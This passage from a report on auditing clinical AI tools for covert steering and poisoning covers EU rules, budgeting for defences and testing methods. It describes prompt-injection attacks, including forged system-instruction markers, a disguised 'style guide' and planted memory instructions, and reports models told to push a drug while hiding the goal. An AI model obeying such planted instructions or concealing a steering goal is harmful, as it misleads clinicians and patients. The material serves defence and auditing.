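The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about manipulation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and manipulated inputs. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical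 devices.

Article 15 protects against unauthorised third parties, so it does little to prevent steering by an operator that rewrites its own prompt. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which could do more to expose steering if they record changes to settings as well as the system's activity.

### When a control moves the gaming elsewhere

Someone who loses one way of making money may turn to another. To study this, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, built a simulated hospital called Medi-Sim. Its care teams can respond to payment rules in five ways. They can exaggerate how complex a case is, favour easy patients, delay costly ones, change the effort they put into each patient, or ration scarce resources. Each team tries to improve its own payoff:

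payoff = α × (revenue − cost) + β × patients' health + θ × bonus − ν × overload²

The weights α and β set how much the team responds to money and to health. Overload is work beyond the team's capacity, and θ and ν are fixed.

When the researchers made audits more likely, upcoding fell but the selection of easy patients more than doubled. The audits made false codes less profitable without changing α, so the teams still wanted a margin and got it by selecting patients who cost less to treat.

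Other controls also had side effects. A bigger bonus pool increased the reward for a high performance score, which was already a poor guide to patients' health. The correlation between the score and true health went from −0.45 with no bonus to −0.84 with the largest one, so the top-scoring teams were increasingly those doing least for their patients. When the hospital gave extra capacity to high-scoring teams instead of those with the longest queues, average waits rose from 1.88 to 2.23 on the simulator's scale.

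Wang and colleagues did not calibrate Medi-Sim to real hospitals, and its teams follow fixed formulas. They also checked beforehand that the simulator reproduced nine known patterns, including the shift from one kind of gaming to another after an audit. The simulation therefore shows how displacement can work, but it isn't independent proof that displacement happens, and "more than doubled" is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real hospital.

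The researchers then had a language model search for a better combination of rules. The best program eliminated upcoding, cut the rate of rejected patients from 0.068 to 0.033 and kept about 75 percent of the funds that a profit-seeking program collected. The search may not have solved displacement, though, because one of the programs it started from had already eliminated upcoding and kept nearly as much money. The search could also adjust some of the formulas for how care teams respond, which no regulator can do.

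Before adding a control, an assessor should predict how the people it constrains might get around it. If a hospital logs changes to its coding tool, managers who want higher bills can coach doctors on what to say to the scribe instead. A sponsor that can no longer pay the vendor can fund more articles. The hospital should measure the likely alternative before the control starts. Without that baseline, it may conclude that manipulation has fallen when it has only shifted to another method.

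Reducing the motive has an advantage here because it makes every route less worthwhile. But simulated teams with weak incentives of both kinds turned patients away, so anyone who introduces flat payments should also track how many people get care.

### A hospital with $180,000 to spend

Suppose a hospital has $180,000 a year to spend and is considering five measures. It worries about two threats: sponsors that pay its vendors, and insiders who corrupt the data its models learn from. The table gives invented costs and the share of the expected harm that each measure would prevent by itself.

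| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm from sponsors prevented | Harm from insiders prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms: flat fees, no sponsor payments, disclosure of funders | $40,000 | 40% | 0% |
| Settings log with a copy held outside | $50,000 | 20% | 30% |
| Independent audit | $90,000 | 30% | 20% |
| Provenance checks and control of training data | $60,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Filters and robust training | $100,000 | 0% | 10% |

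If the measures work independently, the share of harm that remains is the product of the shares each one lets through. A hospital that fears sponsors should buy the contract terms, the log and the audit, which together use the whole budget. They leave 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, of the harm from sponsors, so they prevent about 66 percent.

A hospital that fears insiders should start with the log and the provenance checks. Together they cost $110,000 and prevent 65 percent of the harm from insiders. The remaining $70,000 won't pay for an audit, but it will cover the contract terms, which add some protection against sponsors.

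| Choice | Cost | Harm from sponsors prevented | Harm from insiders prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms, log and audit | $180,000 | 66% | 44% |
| Contract terms, log and provenance checks | $150,000 | 54% | 65% |

The two choices differ in only one measure, so a hospital that is unsure can buy the contract terms and the log while it decides on the remaining measure. On these figures, it should then choose the audit unless it expects insiders to do more than about 57 percent as much harm as sponsors. Neither choice includes filters or robust training, because they cost the most and do little about either threat.

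If sponsors shut out by the contract turned to publishing articles and the terms prevented only 20 percent of the harm, the first choice would prevent 55 percent instead of 66. It would still be the better choice against sponsors, and the audit would matter more, because an auditor can also detect a slant that comes from articles.

The example leaves out the hospital's managers, who ranked third. They would decide how to spend the $180,000, and a manager who profits from a slanted coding tool is unlikely to buy an audit of it. The board, an insurer or Medicare would have to require the audit.

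### Cheap precautions against poisoning

Poisoning's low ranking is a reason not to spend much on defending against it, but some precautions take little staff time. They also help when there has been no attack, for example after a faulty update or a batch of mislabelled scans.

- Keep an untouched copy of every model the hospital runs itself, and of the training data before each retraining. The hospital can then compare versions and go back to the old one.
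- Download open models only from their original publisher, and check the file's hash against the published one. This stops an altered copy from a third party, though not a dishonest publisher.
- Require a second person to approve any large addition to the training data. A lone employee with a grudge would then need an accomplice or many small entries.
- Convert incoming documents to images and have software read the visible text from those. White or microscopic instructions mostly disappear in the process.
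- Turn off memory between conversations in any assistant that staff use for clinical questions, so that an instruction planted by a "Summarize with AI" button can't affect later answers.

If a vendor hosts the model, the first three defences are the vendor's job, and the hospital has to ask for them in the contract. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model on a few thousand notes should treat the second approval as essential, because a small number of bad examples can matter in a dataset that small.

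## Testing a deployed tool for steering

An outside auditor usually can't see a tool's system prompt or its model's weights, but can still ask the tool questions and tally its answers. That is enough to detect fairly strong steering if there is something suitable to compare the answers with.

### Why transcripts aren't enough

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how much an auditor can learn from conversations alone. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, in 12 fields including health, and recorded which option each of 15 models recommended when it had not been told to promote either. They then told each model to promote the other option. The nine open-weight models pushed that option in 54 percent of replies, up from 14 percent without the instruction. When they were also told to hide the goal and sound balanced, they pushed it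 in 26 percent. One of the newest models, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever pushed it.

Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish pushes that an operator had ordered from pushes that a model produced by itself. On their scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The classifiers scored about 94 when the operator hadn't told the model to hide the goal. When the operator had, they scored 61 on the open-weight models and 53 on commercial ones. Two people who judged 50 replies from the hidden-goal test were right 56 and 66 percent of the time. Training on a mix of four kinds of instruction raised the commercial score to 84, but the mix included the hidden-goal instruction itself, and an auditor can't know in advance how an operator will word its instruction.

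Models sometimes push an option without being told to, so a suspicious answer doesn't show that the operator ordered it. The auditor also needs to know what the same model recommends without the operator's instructions.

### The procedure

1. Name the party that would gain and the answer that would pay it, for example the maker of the branded blood-pressure pill and an answer that puts the pill first.
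2. Write matched cases, which are pairs of identical patients that differ in one detail that shouldn't affect the medical answer, such as the insurer, the method of payment or a brand name.
3. Decide which answers are correct before running anything, using guidelines whose authors take no money from the maker. If several drugs would do, list them all.
4. Put every case to the live tool several times, in fresh conversations and from an ordinary account. Do the same with the base model, without the operator's settings.
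5. Compare how often the paying answer appears in each, and whether the gap depends on the detail that varied.
6. Run the same cases again after every update, and on a fixed schedule in case the vendor doesn't announce one.

The first step matters because testing works poorly without a suspected beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a covertly biased model detected nothing until they knew whom it favoured, and little even then.

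| Tool | Who would gain | Answer to count | Detail to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-question tool | Maker of a branded pill | The pill comes first | Whether the patient's insurance covers it |
| Hospital's coding tool | The hospital | A complication that raises the payment | Whether the insurer pays by diagnosis group or by the day |
| Insurer's review program | The insurer | A refusal | Whether the insurer or the patient's employer bears the cost |

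Some of these details can matter for honest reasons. A good adviser may avoid a pill that the patient would have to pay for, so the base model's answers could also change with the patient's insurance. Steering would appear as a larger change in the live tool than in the base model. An outsider can't run the last test alone, because sending invented claims to an insurer could be fraud. A regulator, or an employer that hired the insurer, would have to arrange a test system.

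Matched cases are easy to get wrong. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes edits that changed the words but not the medical meaning, contradicted another part of the chart, or produced an impossible patient. Human reviewers found impossible patients in 29 of 49 cases of one type, so a clinician should read both cases in every pair.

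The choice of answers offered to the tool also affects the result. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) asked four models whether to prescribe an opioid after surgery. All four said yes nearly every time, so the yes-or-no question was uninformative. The paper then asked how much to prescribe, in cases where an expert had marked one week's supply as correct. When the choices were one week or four, GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert in 86 percent of cases. When "two weeks" and "none of the above" were added, it agreed in 59 percent for the same patients. An auditor should vary the answers on offer, or let the tool answer freely as it would for a doctor.

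The base model is the hardest part to obtain, because a vendor may not say which model it uses and may have trained its own. A hospital can ask in its contract for a test copy with neutral instructions. Without one, the auditor can compare several competing tools, but they will differ for many reasons besides steering. If a tool searches the literature, the articles it finds also affect its answer. Roy and colleagues found that merely reordering the retrieved passages changed GPT-5.4's treatment decisions.

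Two checks show whether the audit itself works. The first compares the base model with itself and should find no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test. The second is a positive control, in which the auditor makes a change that the audit should detect, such as telling the base model to favour the pill.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used similar checks on ten models that rated the urgency of 352 children's emergency visits. They dropped one model because it gave the same rating in all five runs for fewer than 4 percent of the children. As a positive control, they added that the child was having a seizure, and their own fine-tuned model raised the urgency every time.

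Running the questions needn't cost much. In Eniolade (2026), *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, two AI agents each completed all 18 security audits from written instructions, for a total of $8 for one agent and $12 for the other. Those audits required the model file and didn't test for steering, but they suggest that writing good cases will cost more than running them.

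### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the base model names the branded pill in 10 percent of cases, and the auditor wants to notice if the live tool names it in 15 percent. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise of that size (the test's power). If the two versions get different cases, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

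where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. This gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per version and 1,360 answers in all.

Giving both versions the same cases usually reduces the number, because differences between patients cancel out. Only the pairs in which the two versions disagree then carry information. If ψ is the share of pairs that disagree and d is the rise to detect, the number of pairs is

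n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − d²)]² / d²

The share of cases on which the two versions disagree is at least as large as the rise, and it equals p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂ if their answers are unrelated. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the same limits for medical tests. In this example, the limits are 5 and 22 percent.

| Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed |
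|---|---|
| 5% (every disagreement favours the pill) | 155 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 470 |
| 22% (answers unrelated) | 690 |

Pairing therefore saves more than three-quarters of the cases at best and nothing at worst.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) is a paired audit of simulated travel agents. A model playing the traveller judged each offer twice, once with a message from an agent that knew about its commission and once with a plain description. Across 143 pairs, one model accepted 7.7 percentage points more offers after the sales message, a clear result. A second model accepted 3.5 points more, a difference of only five pairs. Even if all five changed in the same direction, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 6 percent of the time. Liu needed 270 pairs to establish an effect of about 3 points.

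Repeating a case is useful because answers vary. In spring 2025, Landon, Savage and colleagues put four difficult hospital cases to six tools, five times each (*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, 2025). Some tools changed their recommendation in two of the five runs. OpenEvidence never did, but this doesn't show that it was neutral, because a steered tool could be just as consistent.

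Repeats don't count as new cases, however. If an auditor runs 136 cases five times each and answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.8, the 680 answers carry only as much information as 680 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 160, independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that treat all the answers to one question as a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites research that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

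Testing many drugs requires more cases. With 20 drugs and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5 percent among the 20 tests corrects for this, but raises the number of cases needed per version from 680 to about 1,300. If the drugs all treat high blood pressure, the auditor can use the same cases for all of them. If they treat 20 different diseases, the audit needs 52,000 answers. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, offers less strict corrections, but applies them to every comparison the auditor made, including any the auditor might be tempted to leave out.

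Testing cannot feasibly detect very weak steering. Practice Fusion's sales projection required a rise of only one patient in 2,700, and detecting a rise that small from a base of 10 percent would take roughly 10 million cases per version.

### When a difference isn't steering

A tool may favour a well-known brand even when nobody has paid for it, and a test could mistake this for sponsorship. In Chu and Hou's study, models preferred a known skincare brand to invented ones every time without any payment, and *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search ranked the same web page lower when it carried an invented brand name. This kind of preference should also appear in the base model, so comparing the deployed tool with the base model removes most of it.

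Answers can also vary with who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that, among answers naming the antidepressant sertraline, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5 percent of those given to clinicians and 35.3 percent of those given to patients. An auditor who compared a live tool's answers to patients with a base model's answers to doctors could mistake this difference for promotion.

Insurance details can change a model's answer even when nobody profits. Aljohani and colleagues told their models to ignore insurance, but the most stable one still changed its urgency rating for 8.5 percent of the children when the input described them as commercially insured, mostly to a less urgent rating. For children described as uninsured, it changed 5.7 percent of ratings.

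Operators also have honest reasons to change a model's behaviour. A control drug helps to separate the effects of those changes from a sponsor's influence. Suppose the live tool names the suspected pill in 15 percent of cases, and the base model names it in 10 percent. For a similar branded pill whose maker has no deal with the vendor, the figures are 13 and 10 percent. The operator's settings seem to favour brands in general by 3 points, which leaves 2 points specific to the suspected pill. Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of double comparison. It requires four groups instead of two, and about twice as many cases in each to detect an effect of the same size.

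A doctor's suggestions are a bigger source of error. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models, 20 times each, with and without a clinician's opinion, and told every model to do its own analysis. After an expert's opinion, models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they copied the expert. After a misleading opinion, they listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed.

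This can mislead an auditor who uses doctors' real questions. If a drug maker's sales staff have persuaded doctors to ask about its pill, even a neutral tool may recommend the pill to those doctors more often. Test questions should leave out the doctor's preference, or mention each competing drug equally often. Lopez and colleagues also found that adding a line admitting the clinician's uncertainty restored most of the accuracy that three of the models had lost to a misleading opinion. An auditor could add such a line to a suspicious question. If the tool then stops favouring the pill, it was more likely copying the doctor's opinion than steering the doctor.

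If a new trial shows that the pill prevents more strokes, a live tool that searches the literature may rightly begin to recommend it months before anyone retrains the base model. The auditor should therefore check the date of every guideline, and ask clinicians whether each answer is defensible without telling them which version produced it.

### Looking inside the model

Someone with access to a model's internal activity can look there for evidence of steering that doesn't appear in its answer. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tried this with covert drug recommendations in *What the model knows but does not say*. They asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to recommend treatment for high blood pressure, using 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images. They then inserted an instruction into copies of these, telling the model to prefer aspirin and nifedipine, a common blood-pressure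 drug, and to present the choice as neutral. One version of the instruction was disguised as a hospital style guide, and the other imitated the markers that separate a system instruction from other text.

A second program, the verbaliser, translated the model's internal activity into ordinary language. A third model, which did not receive the original documents, then checked the answer and the translation separately for signs of manipulation.

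| Input | Answers recommending nifedipine | Flagged from the answer | Flagged from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, no instruction | 0 of 50 | 4% | 2% |
| Letters, style guide | 35 of 50 | 24% | 78% |
| Letters, forged system instruction | 50 of 50 | 0% | 14% |
| Images, no instruction | 0 of 19 | 5% | 5% |
| Images, style guide | 18 of 19 | 53% | 95% |
| Images, forged system instruction | 9 of 19 | 21% | 79% |

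Answers produced under the style guide were easier to catch because many revealed the instruction. In 30 of the 50 letter cases, the model cited an "institutional prescribing note", and 11 of the 12 answers that the judge flagged contained that disclosure. With the forged system instruction, no answer mentioned any directive. In the letters, the forged instruction was the most effective form and the hardest to detect, even from the model's internal activity.

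The method did better when the instruction told the model to leave illnesses out of its summary of a letter. The judge caught at least 90 percent of those cases from the model's internal activity and at most 4 percent from its answer. This result held for a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, but the result for drugs mostly didn't. The judge flagged 34 percent of the style-guide cases from Llama's internal activity. It flagged 12 percent with the forged system instruction, the same as with no instruction.

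Two doctors also read a sample of Gemma's answers. They flagged the drug recommendations based on images more often than the judge did when it read the same answers, but no more often than the judge did when it used the internal activity. The samples are small. The judge's instructions also described the types of attack in the experiment, so an unfamiliar attack might be harder to spot.

An outside auditor rarely has access to a model's internal activity, and a vendor that sells recommendations has little reason to provide it. An operator's real system prompt also probably resembles the forged instruction more than the style guide. If so, the method would be weakest in the case that matters most to an audit for steering. Counting answers works much better here. Gemma never recommended nifedipine without the instruction and always did when a letter contained the forged one, so comparing the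 two versions would have exposed the manipulation within a few cases.

### Testing outcomes

Hospitals, insurers and regulators also hold records of what happened after a tool went live. These cover far more patients than an auditor could invent, and because they come from real use, a vendor can't hide steering from them by making the tool behave well only during tests. But many other things change at the same time, so a change in the records may not be due to the tool.

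To test a coding tool, the auditor can compare how often a diagnosis appears with how often patients receive treatment for it, as the Blue Cross Blue Shield analysts did for anaemia after childbirth. If coding of the diagnosis rises but treatment doesn't, the codes need checking. But the claims may miss cheap treatments, and the hospital may have started taking different patients or following new coding rules.

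Denials are harder to interpret. Suppose an insurer denies 100 requests a month, and patients appeal 12 of the denials and win 10. After a change to its tool's settings, the insurer denies 200, and the extra denials are all for cheap tests that nobody appeals. Patients still appeal 12 and win 10. The share of appeals they win hasn't changed, and the share of denials that the insurer reverses has fallen from 10 to 5 percent, which looks like an improvement. A rise in denials may also have a legitimate cause, such as a wave of unjustified requests. Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of the denials to tell whether they were justified.

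For a tool that answers drug questions, the auditor can compare prescribing before and after a configuration change, using doctors without the tool as a control. If the sponsor's pill rises from 10 to 13 percent of prescriptions among users and from 10 to 12 percent among other doctors, the change accounts for at most about 1 point. Even that point is doubtful if the users were already keener on new drugs, or if the sponsor aimed an advertising campaign at them in the same month. The cleanest test, which requires the vendor's cooperation, is to introduce the change at randomly chosen clinics first.

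### What a clean result leaves open

A tool may still be steering even if an audit finds no significant difference. When both versions name the pill in 10 percent of 680 separate cases, the true difference could be about 3 percentage points in either direction. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a rise would matter, and call the result clean only if the data rule out a rise that large. Similarly, an event that never occurs in 300 cases could still have a true rate of up to 1 percent, by the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains for drug side effects.

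The steering may also affect only certain questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a service that sends some prompts to a different model, depending on their content or the user's history. An overall rise from 10 to 15 percent could come from a rise from 10 to 60 percent in a tenth of cases and no change in the rest. About 20 of the affected cases per version would be enough to reveal it, but an auditor who didn't include that kind of patient would miss it. A clean result also wouldn't cover a deal that starts the following month, or settings that apply only to another hospital's account.

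Comparing a live tool with its base model also can't detect a bias that both share. If a drug maker's one-sided articles influenced the base model in training, both may favour its pill equally, and the comparison will show no difference. Only the correct answers set in the third step can reveal that bias, provided the maker didn't influence the guidelines as well.
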